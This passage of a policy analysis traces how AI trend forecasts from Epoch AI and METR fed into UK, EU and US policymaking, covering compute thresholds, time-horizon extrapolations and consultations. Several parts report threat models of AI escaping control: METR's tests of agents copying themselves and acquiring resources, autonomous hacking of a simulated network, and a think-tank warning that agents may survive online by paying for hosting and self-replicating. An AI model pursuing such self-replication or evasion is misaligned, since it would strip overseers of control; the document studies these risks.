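These numbers mattered because the committee was considering a "sovereign" language model for the public sector. It weighed three options: buy a commercial product, build a model from scratch, or pay an outside developer to make one that would run on secure government machines. It preferred the third. The committee had said that value for money would be key to every option, but the reason it gave against building from scratch was that government is badly suited to high-risk research and development, and its recommendation doesn't include Epoch's figures.

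The committee concluded that the government would struggle to afford the scale needed to keep up, but it gave no figure. Epoch's estimates would have strengthened that case. In the government's response, Donelan (2024), then science secretary, listed £300 million for two new research supercomputers, £1.5 billion of commitments to computing as a whole, and the investments Microsoft and Google had promised to make in Britain. At 2024 exchange rates, the £300 million was within Epoch's range for the infrastructure behind a single leading model, and the top of Epoch's three-year estimate was well above the £1.5 billion.

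In oral evidence recorded by UK Parliament, the minister Viscount Camrose said that the government could see the advantages of a sovereign model in principle but would wait for evidence. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, later said that training models to rival GPT-4 or Gemini would be "pointless, because of the prohibitive costs", and that Britain should back medium-sized models trained on its own data, according to The Stack.

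### The forecast that the government accepted

The claim the committee adopted most strongly contained no figures. Early in the report, the committee wrote that language models were "likely to introduce some epoch-defining changes". In the executive summary, it wrote that they "will introduce" such changes, which it compared to the invention of the internet. By the end of the chapter on trends, it had made the comparison a formal conclusion, without "likely" or a footnote.

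Donelan agreed in nearly the same words. The section on future trends in the government's response contains none of the figures for compute, data or cost, but it adds a forecast that the UK's AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035. It is hard to see what evidence could have led ministers to reject the internet comparison, or what they would have done differently if they had. With a growth rate, they could at least have judged how soon to look again.

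The argument that followed was about other issues, and in May 2024 the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote back to the government to press for more action on copyright and market competition (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Committee publishes Government response to Large Language Models report*, 2024). Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, after a change of government and more than a quarter of the way through the three-year period (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

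### Catastrophic risk and nearer harms

The committee thought ministers had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". When the report came out, Stowell warned against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", a phrase the law firm Burges Salmon quoted in its summary.

The committee compared risks using the scale in the government's National Risk Register. A catastrophic event kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A moderate one kills between 41 and 200, or costs hundreds of millions. The committee expected minor to moderate harm within three years from cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation, mostly because AI would make existing crimes easier and cheaper.

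Much of this evidence was about things already happening. The Internet Watch Foundation had confirmed that people were using image generators to make realistic abuse material. Some figures, however, were no more certain than the long-range forecasts. Lyric Jain, whose company sells services to counter disinformation, estimated that Russia's online campaign around the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000. The first estimate covers a whole campaign and the second only its content, so together they don't show a 10,000-fold saving.

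The committee's conclusion about catastrophic risk was stronger than its account of the evidence. It first wrote that most of its evidence suggested catastrophic events were "less likely" within three years, then concluded that they were "not likely", though it still did not rule them out. "Less likely" is a comparison, presumably with nearer harms, and would be true even if the chance of a catastrophe were quite large.

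The committee based this judgement on one panel of four witnesses and on written evidence from the Royal Academy of Engineering, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the science department. Three of the five written sources were companies that develop or sell the models. Elsewhere, the committee warned that some organisations might have an interest in overstating or understating risks, and it devoted several pages to the danger that companies would capture their regulators. The companies may still have been right about the three-year period, but an independent forecast would have been a useful check.

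The committee's report cited METR's work in a footnote. In 2023, Megan Kinniment and colleagues, in the team that became METR, tested whether AI agents could copy themselves, acquire resources and adapt to obstacles. The agents managed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that this gave little assurance about the next generation of models, for instance ones with 100 times the effective compute. The committee kept the main caveat, reporting that such abilities did not yet exist but that it could not rule out sudden leaps. It left out the factor of 100, which readers could have used to estimate when the reassurance might no longer hold. If raw compute doubles every six months, it alone grows 100-fold in about 40 months.

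The evidence on existential risk was even thinner. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, but could not say with certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to develop it. The committee also cited surveys, through a government paper, that put the chance of human-level intelligence by 2035 at 10%. In January 2024, weeks before the report went to print, AI Impacts published its 2023 survey, in which researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. The questions differ and neither date is very reliable, but the newer one fell almost within the three-year period the committee was considering.

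The committee concluded from this that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and "highly likely not within the next decade". It didn't define these phrases, but they match a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%. The committee surely meant that the chance of an existential disaster within ten years was much smaller than the 10–20% this implies, since it described worries about one as "exaggerated" and called the chance "remote", which means 5% or less on the same scale.

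The committee made a convincing case, without needing a forecast, that ministers should deal with crimes already under way. But its claim that the larger worries were exaggerated depended on a forecast, and the one it had was weak. It made a stronger case when it asked how anyone would know if the danger were growing. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told members that catastrophic AI risk, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning indicators. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how such a catastrophe could happen and what the warning signs would be.

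It also wanted mandatory safety tests for the most powerful models. Donelan accepted that binding rules for their developers might be needed, but said the government would not rush to legislate before it fully understood the risks.

### The three-year outlook by late 2026

By December 2026, fewer than three months of the three years remained, and some of the committee's forecasts had held up well. It had expected open models to spread without overtaking the best closed ones, and in late 2026 the best downloadable models were still some months behind. It had also expected AI to make familiar crimes easier before making new ones possible. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it described as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted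 hacks* (2026).

The committee most underestimated what models could do unaided. In early 2024 it wrote that they struggled with multi-step tasks, and that "some improvements within three years" were highly likely in this and several other areas. On METR's measure, the time horizon of the leading models rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to more than 16 hours by May 2026. The committee had warned of sudden leaps that nobody could forecast, but METR's data, which the committee did not yet have, show something closer to a steady doubling. The committee had also said that some automation of AI development might occur, and METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled seems to confirm this.

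By then, no publicly known event attributable to a language model had killed 1,000 people, so the forecast about catastrophes had held. But models had gained the abilities behind one of the committee's scenarios, which involved agents that could carry out sophisticated hacking on their own. The committee had noted that such agents did not yet exist. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had no human help, but the testers had switched off their safeguards and the network had no active defenders.

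The same institute was supposed to provide the warning indicators. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how quickly models are improving at tasks such as hacking. It came out in December 2025, 22 months after the committee asked for an assessment as an immediate priority.

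## EU consultations on the rules for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, contains a compute threshold, whereas nothing in British law depended on Epoch's figures when the House of Lords committee cited them. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. Systemic risks are large-scale harms from the most advanced models, for instance if a model made it easier to develop biological weapons.

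The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what the developer of such a model must do. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a longer deadline for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

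Someone has to estimate how much compute each model used, and the Commission needs to know how many models will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the next few years. Epoch AI works on both questions. The Commission held two consultations before providers' duties applied, one in 2024 on a code of practice and one in 2025 on the guidelines. The threshold was already law by then, so neither consultation could change it.

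### Estimating training compute

For most language models, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 comes from the work done on each token. The model uses about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

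A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under the line. The developer would cross it by training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens.

The formula can mislead for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. The AI Office's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), told developers to count only the active parameters. The final guidelines give the formula only for some dense models, which use all of their parameters on each token.

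Developers can instead work from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed achieved. U is often a guess. For one image model, the draft assumed a U of 56% and estimated 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while the final guidelines assumed 50% and estimated about 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission allows developers to use any estimation method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Even if the 70-billion-parameter model's true figure were 30% higher than estimated, it would be 8.2 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

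Outsiders have much less information. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly known models that it estimated at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below but might not be. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For most of the others, the developer had not published enough detail for Epoch to use either formula properly.

In some of these cases, Epoch AI estimated a model's compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute was known. To check the method, it left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one model that had used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25, twice the threshold. An official relying on that estimate would have suspected a breach, even though the developer would have been right not to notify anyone.

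Epoch AI also had to make judgement calls. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed the model at 10^25 anyway because it performed better than an earlier model that had used that much, but better training methods could explain its scores just as well. The list is good evidence that dozens of models were near or over the threshold, but it doesn't show which side many of them were on.

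### The 2024 consultation on the code of practice

The code of practice sets out measures that developers can adopt to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office opened a consultation on it in July 2024. The consultation closed on 18 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and covered transparency, copyright, and how to classify, assess and reduce systemic risks. COMMUNIA, which campaigns on copyright, published its response and the outline of the questionnaire. The first of the questionnaire's three sections covered only documentation, copyright and summaries of training data.

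The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) reports almost 430 submissions. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the number at 427 and reports 354 more from a later survey on the first draft. These totals don't show whose data the respondents used. The drafters then revised the text through several rounds of feedback, so readers would need the individual submissions to trace a passage in the code to a particular research group.

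Forecasts of training compute were also a poor fit for this consultation. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, ruled out using the code to update the thresholds. Even if a respondent had shown that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, the drafters could not have changed it. Evidence about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, which is closer to METR's work, was more relevant to the code.

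### The 2025 consultation on the guidelines

The second consultation ran from 22 April to noon on 22 May 2025. The European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025) invited developers, civil society groups, academics, other experts and public authorities to respond. The AI Office asked for views on what counts as a general-purpose model, who counts as its provider, when a release counts as putting it on the market, and how to estimate compute. The consultation also covered open-source exemptions, transitional rules and enforcement.

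Compute mattered most in deciding which models are general-purpose. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, models with at least a billion parameters and trained with "a large amount of data" should qualify, but the Act doesn't specify how much data that is. To settle this, the AI Office proposed a second, much lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images. The Commission raised it to 10^23 in the final guidelines of 18 July.

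By the formula above, a model with one billion parameters would reach the draft threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and the final threshold after about 17 trillion.

The Commission made this tenfold change because it had revised the set of models it treated as typical, not because it had found errors in its estimates. The draft used four models with roughly one to a few billion parameters, trained with between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In a footnote to the final version, the Commission explained that academic groups and non-profits had trained some of these models only for research. It judged those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover, dropped them, and used a new set of eight, seven of which had taken about 10^23 FLOP or more.

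There are good reasons to spare university labs this paperwork, but the choice of examples was a policy decision that the Commission could not have based on compute estimates alone. Even the higher threshold of 10^23 covers many models. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 that were likely above it.

The guidelines don't name any respondents or give their number where they acknowledge the consultation, and the footnote about the new threshold doesn't mention a response either. Someone may have persuaded the Commission to change its examples, but the document doesn't show who, or whether they used a trend researcher's data.

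### Trend researchers in the Commission's documents

The clearest use of a trend researcher's work is in the Commission's questions and answers. The Commission states that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros, and cites Epoch AI by name with a link to its 2024 study of training costs. The December 2024 version has the same citation. Epoch AI had already published the figure, so it didn't need to answer a consultation to bring it to officials' attention.

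One example in the guidelines assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half of that. At this rate, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the final training run comes to about $11 million, not counting staff, experiments and failed attempts. At that cost, the strictest rules are unlikely to reach smaller companies soon, but the estimate will go out of date as chips improve and more companies can afford such a run.

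Researchers also contributed through the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. The JRC (2025) says that it ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and that their work informed the guidelines. It published six of their reports in October 2025. Neither the JRC's announcement nor the guidelines' acknowledgement of the pool shows which parts of the text came from the experts.

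One of the reports, *A proposal to identify high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models*, is by Marius Hobbhahn, who also co-wrote the 2022 Epoch forecast about training data that the Lords committee later used. Hobbhahn proposed measuring capability more directly. Officials would collect models' scores on a varied set of existing benchmarks and apply principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into one or a few numbers. They could then compare a new model's overall score with those of the most advanced models.

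In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission kept compute as the main test and left open the possibility of using benchmarks later. It names no trend research group in the sections on thresholds or the annex on compute, and it cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues for the formula.

### How many models will cross the line

In mid-2024, very few models were known to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported exceeding that threshold, and names three others that Epoch AI had estimated to be above it. A year later, Epoch AI listed 33 models above the threshold. Part of the increase came from more thorough searching, since at least ten of the 33 had already been released by July 2024.

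Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggest that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will keep growing fast. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning estimated that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Epoch AI published its projection on 30 May, eight days after the guidelines consultation closed, and focused on a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP.

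Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest training run in each future year from spending on the computing cluster, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimated how many notable models developers would release, and distributed them across smaller amounts of compute in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. (Epoch AI calls a model notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, very expensive or historically important.) Finally, it drew random samples from this distribution and counted the models above the compute threshold. It did this for three scenarios.

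| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models that year with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The median scenario mostly continues past trends, but Epoch AI also adjusted the inputs by judgement. It reduced the assumed spending because the projected training runs in the median and aggressive scenarios would together have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030. It also asked 13 staff members for their own forecasts and chose scenarios that roughly matched the average. This is a sensible way to catch absurd results, but it makes the projection partly a personal forecast by its staff.

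Neither forecast gives the number of models the AI Office will supervise. Some of the forecast models will never go on sale in the EU, and developers can argue that a particular model should be exempt. Epoch AI also counts all versions built on one large training run as a single model. The final guidelines treat a developer's own updates in much the same way, but another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The two forecasts are also not independent, because Kumar and Manning relied mainly on Epoch AI's dataset.

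Even the conservative scenario implies much more work than supervising the "handful of companies" the Commission described in its questions and answers. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

The AI Act gives some support for raising the 10^25 compute threshold. The threshold is meant to identify models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the Commission's guidelines say that this does not mean a fixed level of ability. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with the most compute in the world will have used only about a tenth as much as the leading model 18 months later. By February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 had used an estimated 46 times the threshold.

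There is also a case for leaving the compute threshold unchanged. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it doesn't become safer because a competitor releases a better one. Society may adapt, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, but the amount of compute the latest models use doesn't show whether it has. Trend data can show how many models a threshold would cover, but not whether regulators should care about the most advanced models or about all models above some level of danger.

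### How well compute tracks capability

The AI Office called compute an "imperfect proxy" in the consultation draft. It defended the choice by arguing that benchmarks were still too immature and that compute gave the most legal certainty. As with RAND's proposed threshold, developers can also apply it before training starts. A single number is easy to check for the many small companies that only need to confirm that they are far below it. Compute also predicts performance to some extent, which is why Epoch AI could estimate one from the other.

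The main objection is that the relationship between compute and capability is too loose, since efficient training can keep a capable model below a fixed threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes this argument and adds that most companies don't disclose their compute, so everyone depends on third-party estimates. The paper's own table illustrates this problem, giving 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5, whereas Epoch AI's list gives that figure for an earlier model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Either Epoch AI revised its estimate or someone attached the number to the wrong model.

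The rules on what compute to count also leave gaps. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concluded from the wording of the Act that compute used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, probably counts towards the 10^25 threshold. The final guidelines confirm this, and also count the compute used to generate private training data. But when a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the large one doesn't count, so the small model can gain much of the large one's ability and still fall under the threshold.

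Another difficulty is that models can score better by using more computation on each answer, without any extra training compute. This is why Epoch AI did not try to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores.

These objections are not decisive, because compute is not the only criterion. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it can take the number of users into account. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption. Compute therefore works as a first filter, and its errors matter less if the Commission has the staff and tests to correct them.

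Some respondents to the guidelines wanted criteria beyond compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepted compute "for now" but asked for an optional route based on capabilities. It conceded that benchmarks alone did not yet give legal certainty, because models quickly reach top scores and nobody has standardised the tests.

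A rebuttal may also rely on extrapolation. The developer has to notify the Commission when it expects to cross the threshold, which may be before the model exists. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore invites the developer to submit forecast benchmark results, based for example on scaling analyses. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Because the developer would benefit from a low forecast, officials will need independent data to check it.

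A report in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* examines how regulators might verify the training runs that companies declare and detect undeclared ones.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technological change makes this necessary. It would do this through a delegated act, a legal measure it can adopt without reopening the whole law. The European Parliament and the member state governments can each block such an act within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. Members of Parliament would then have a direct reason to question whoever supplied the figures behind the new threshold. At recent growth rates, the largest training runs would roughly double in size during a six-month review.

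## METR and the 2025 consultation on the US AI Action Plan

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan soon after taking office in January 2025. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on 6 February for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), asked the American public which policy actions should have the highest priority in the plan. This was a much broader question than the detailed ones European officials had asked about thresholds. The request listed 20 possible topics, including chips and export controls. The pace of AI progress was not on the list, though people could write about anything relevant to AI policy.

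Each respondent could send one document of up to 15 pages by 15 March. The document had to state that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution", so officials could copy a figure or proposal into the plan without naming its source.

The government's computing research office, NITRD, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates. About 755 came from organisations and academics, according to an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Nearly all the rest came from individuals worried about copyright.

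Just Security, an online law and policy journal, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks among the respondents, but no trend research group. METR gave officials a growth rate and a date, while some other respondents described the pace of progress only in words. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, began by telling officials that AI had advanced "at a breakneck pace" and would advance further during Trump's term.

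### METR's forecast

METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) is dated 15 March, the day of the deadline, and fills all 15 pages allowed. One paragraph covers the time-horizon trend, based on "forthcoming research" that METR published four days later. METR wrote that the time horizon had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, and that if the trend continued, AI systems would handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts" within five years.

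The first claim was cautious, because growth of exactly 100-fold in five years means one doubling every nine months, while METR's seven-month doubling time gives about 380-fold. METR didn't state that doubling time in its response.

The forecast was much less cautious. METR measures the horizon at 50% success, but told officials only that it used "a given level of reliability". Few readers would guess that a system working "at or above the level of human experts" might fail half the time. METR also left out that most of its tasks involved software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that accompanied METR's research, gave a five-year forecast about software tasks that take people "days or weeks", though it also said month-long projects would follow if the trend lasted to the end of the decade. The White House therefore received the broadest version of the claim.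 Nobody questioned METR about it in public, whereas senators could do so when METR testified in September 2026.

METR was just as brief with other people's forecasts. It quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thought AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027. The heads of both companies were raising money on such expectations. METR also cited AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which researchers gave a more than 10% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2028, but it didn't mention that the same researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047.

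METR was more careful about its own tests of AI research skills. Models had matched the 37th percentile of human experts, but it said they still lagged behind the best professionals.

Epoch AI appears not to have sent its own response. OSTP wanted policy recommendations, which Epoch AI doesn't make. But METR's response presented the work of three trend research groups to the White House, including Epoch AI's. METR cited an Epoch AI article when it proposed asking developers how they split their research budgets between computing and staff, as an early sign that AI was replacing researchers.

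### How METR got to five years

A working month is about 167 hours, one-twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Starting from 30 minutes:

log₂(167 / 0.5) = log₂(334) ≈ 8.4 doublings

8.4 × 7 months ≈ 59 months ≈ 4.9 years

This only just fits within five years. With a doubling time of seven and a half months, it would take 5.2 years. But "over 30 minutes" understated the starting point. METR later listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of March 2025, at 56 minutes on the original tasks, and starting from there reduces the time to about 4.4 years.

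The forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. METR calculated that a tenfold error in the measured horizons would move the date by only about two years. It was "fairly confident" of between one and four doublings a year, which, starting from a 30-minute horizon, puts month-long tasks 2.1 to 8.4 years away. It also found that using only the data from 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward by about two and a half years. Officials received none of these ranges, although one more sentence would have been enough to include them.

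Requiring a higher success rate pushes the date back. A forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), relayed METR's finding that GPT-5 could handle tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. That is a 5.5-fold gap, so a model needs about 2.5 more doublings to reach the same task length at 80%. The table counts from March 2025 and uses the same doubling times for both success rates because METR has found very similar trends at the two.

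| Success rate | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 8.4 | 4.9 years | Early 2030 |
| 50% | 4 months | 8.4 | 2.8 years | End of 2027 |
| 80% | 7 months | 10.8 | 6.3 years | Mid-2031 |
| 80% | 4 months | 10.8 | 3.6 years | Autumn 2028 |

The 80% rows are less reliable than they look because METR fits a curve with only two parameters, so it can't estimate the 80% horizon independently of the 50% one. If a model gets better at very long tasks, its calculated 80% horizon can fall. Extending GPT-5's curve to 98% success would add almost seven doublings to the 50% figure, or four years at the slower rate, but nobody has measured horizons at that level.

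The starting point of 30 minutes raises another problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR started its extrapolation at the top of that range, which would have been a reason to expect slower growth beyond it.

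### The forecast 20 months later

Growth sped up instead. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that these were doubling about every 3.6 months. Starting from 30 minutes, the horizon would have reached only 3.6 hours by then with a seven-month doubling time, or 16 hours with a four-month doubling time. Starting from 56 minutes, it would have reached 6.8 hours or 30 hours, respectively.

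The two measurements use different tasks, so the comparison is rough. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had done them. The other times were estimated, and the November set included even longer tasks.

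The new tasks probably don't explain the whole difference. It is much more likely that METR's original trend was too slow. Counting from 56 minutes, the 27-hour figure is four times what the seven-month trend predicts, but the largest shift for any model in January was by a factor of about 2.4. A shift of that size would close the gap only if it combined with the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered, and in the same direction.

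Going from 27 hours to a working month takes another 2.6 doublings, which models would complete around September 2027 at the latest rate. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months and the required success rate were 80%, models would reach a working month in late 2029, still within METR's five years. For software tasks that a program can score, the forecast will probably come true early.

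But METR told the White House about "month-long tasks" without that restriction, and the evidence for the broader claim is much weaker. Newsroom America reports that in one of the November tests that called for judgement, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam reports that the length of task AI could handle in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's data implied. This evidence supports planning for AI that can do any month-long job by 2030 much less than it supports planning for AI programmers.

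### What reached the Action Plan

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It has no legal force, though Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out parts of it. The plan doesn't cite METR, mention the time horizon or give a date for any AI capability, but several of its proposals resemble METR's four recommendations.

| METR's recommendation | Closest proposal in the Action Plan |
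|---|---|
| Help leading developers protect their models from theft and insiders | Agencies should work with developers against hackers and insider threats, and set standards for high-security data centres |
| Create standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, including long-horizon autonomy and automated AI research | Government testers should evaluate leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks |
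| Prepare to require reporting, outside oversight and tighter security above certain thresholds | None |
| Measure how far AI is automating research and development | Statistical agencies should study AI's effect on jobs, using data they already collect |

The last row has the most specific overlap. METR asked the government to approve extra AI questions in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau uses to track firms' use of AI. The Action Plan names the same survey. But the plan proposes using existing data, whereas METR wanted new questions and was mainly interested in the automation of research. The Census Bureau was already running the survey, so officials did not need METR to point it out.

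Anthropic's response also proposed help with security, government testing for national security risks and better Census data on AI's economic effects. Officials could reuse any response without attribution, so a matching proposal in the Action Plan could have come from METR, Anthropic or the officials' own staff.

An idea that few others had put forward would be better evidence. METR's most distinctive proposals were to set standards for measuring autonomy over long tasks and AI's ability to do AI research, and to track how developers divide their budgets between computing and staff. The plan includes none of these. METR also suggested using the Biden administration's chip export rules as the basis for a system for reporting large training runs, but the Trump administration dropped those rules that May.

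The responses seem to have had limited influence where they differed from the administration's existing priorities. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded raised copyright, but the IAPP found nothing about it in the plan. Few organisations had asked for action against "woke AI", yet it became a top priority. The IAPP found that the plan reflected popular requests for AI education, more energy and work with industry, but the administration had its own reasons to want all three.

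METR's submission shares several recommendations with the plan but has not been shown to have influenced any of them. People elsewhere in government may also have read it, because NITRD said in a later request that the Action Plan responses would also help officials write a national strategy for AI research.

### Later requests

Two requests that followed the Action Plan covered narrower subjects, which gave forecasters little reason to reply. In September 2025, OSTP (2025) asked which federal rules unnecessarily hindered AI. That November, the Department of Energy (2025) asked how its national laboratories could work with industry to prepare scientific data for AI models.

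In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, asked about the security of AI agents. In question 1(d), it asked how the risks had changed over time and how they were "likely to evolve in the future". Respondents could answer this with trend data, whereas OSTP had asked no such question a year earlier.

Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*. In answer to question 1(d), they pointed to the rapid spread of OpenClaw, a platform for running agents that had become popular that January. They said agents might "before long" be able to survive online with no human in charge, by earning money, paying for their own hosting and copying themselves to other machines. They wrote that the minimum abilities for this were "not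 far off". They advised CAISI to work out which abilities would mark that point and to monitor how agents behaved on platforms like OpenClaw.

They gave no date, probability or growth rate, even though CAISI had asked about the future. The answer's only link to trend research was to an Epoch AI page comparing the best models with those that run on consumer graphics chips, which they used to support the general point that AI was becoming more powerful and cheaper. How far the consumer-chip models lag behind the best ones would have been more useful to CAISI, because it gives a rough idea of how soon anyone with a good home computer could run an agent as capable as today's best.

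## Congressional hearings on AI competition with China, 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and June 2026, witnesses at four congressional hearings used chip counts and forecasts of AI progress to argue about China. They wanted Congress to tighten export controls, protect companies' secrets or pay for safety testing. None of the witnesses worked for a trend research group.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who worked at CSET, spoke to a House Judiciary subcommittee about trade secrets in May 2025. That June, the House China committee heard Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) gives the details behind several of his spoken claims. In April 2026 the same committee heard Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute. *China’s Illicit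 Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) draws heavily on Epoch AI. In June 2026 David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, presented chip estimates to the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). The hearing also dealt with jobs and affordability.

Their numbers came from company executives, Anthropic, Epoch AI and four policy groups: the Center for a New American Security, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations.

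| Witness | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Company heads expect human-level AI within 2–5 years | Three chief executives |
| Clark | "Powerful AI" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 | His own belief |
| Clark | DeepSeek's R1 model was about six months behind | Anthropic's tests |
| Clark | The US needs 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Anthropic's estimate |
| Beall | Smugglers took about 100,000 AI chips into China in 2024 | Center for a New American Security and Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
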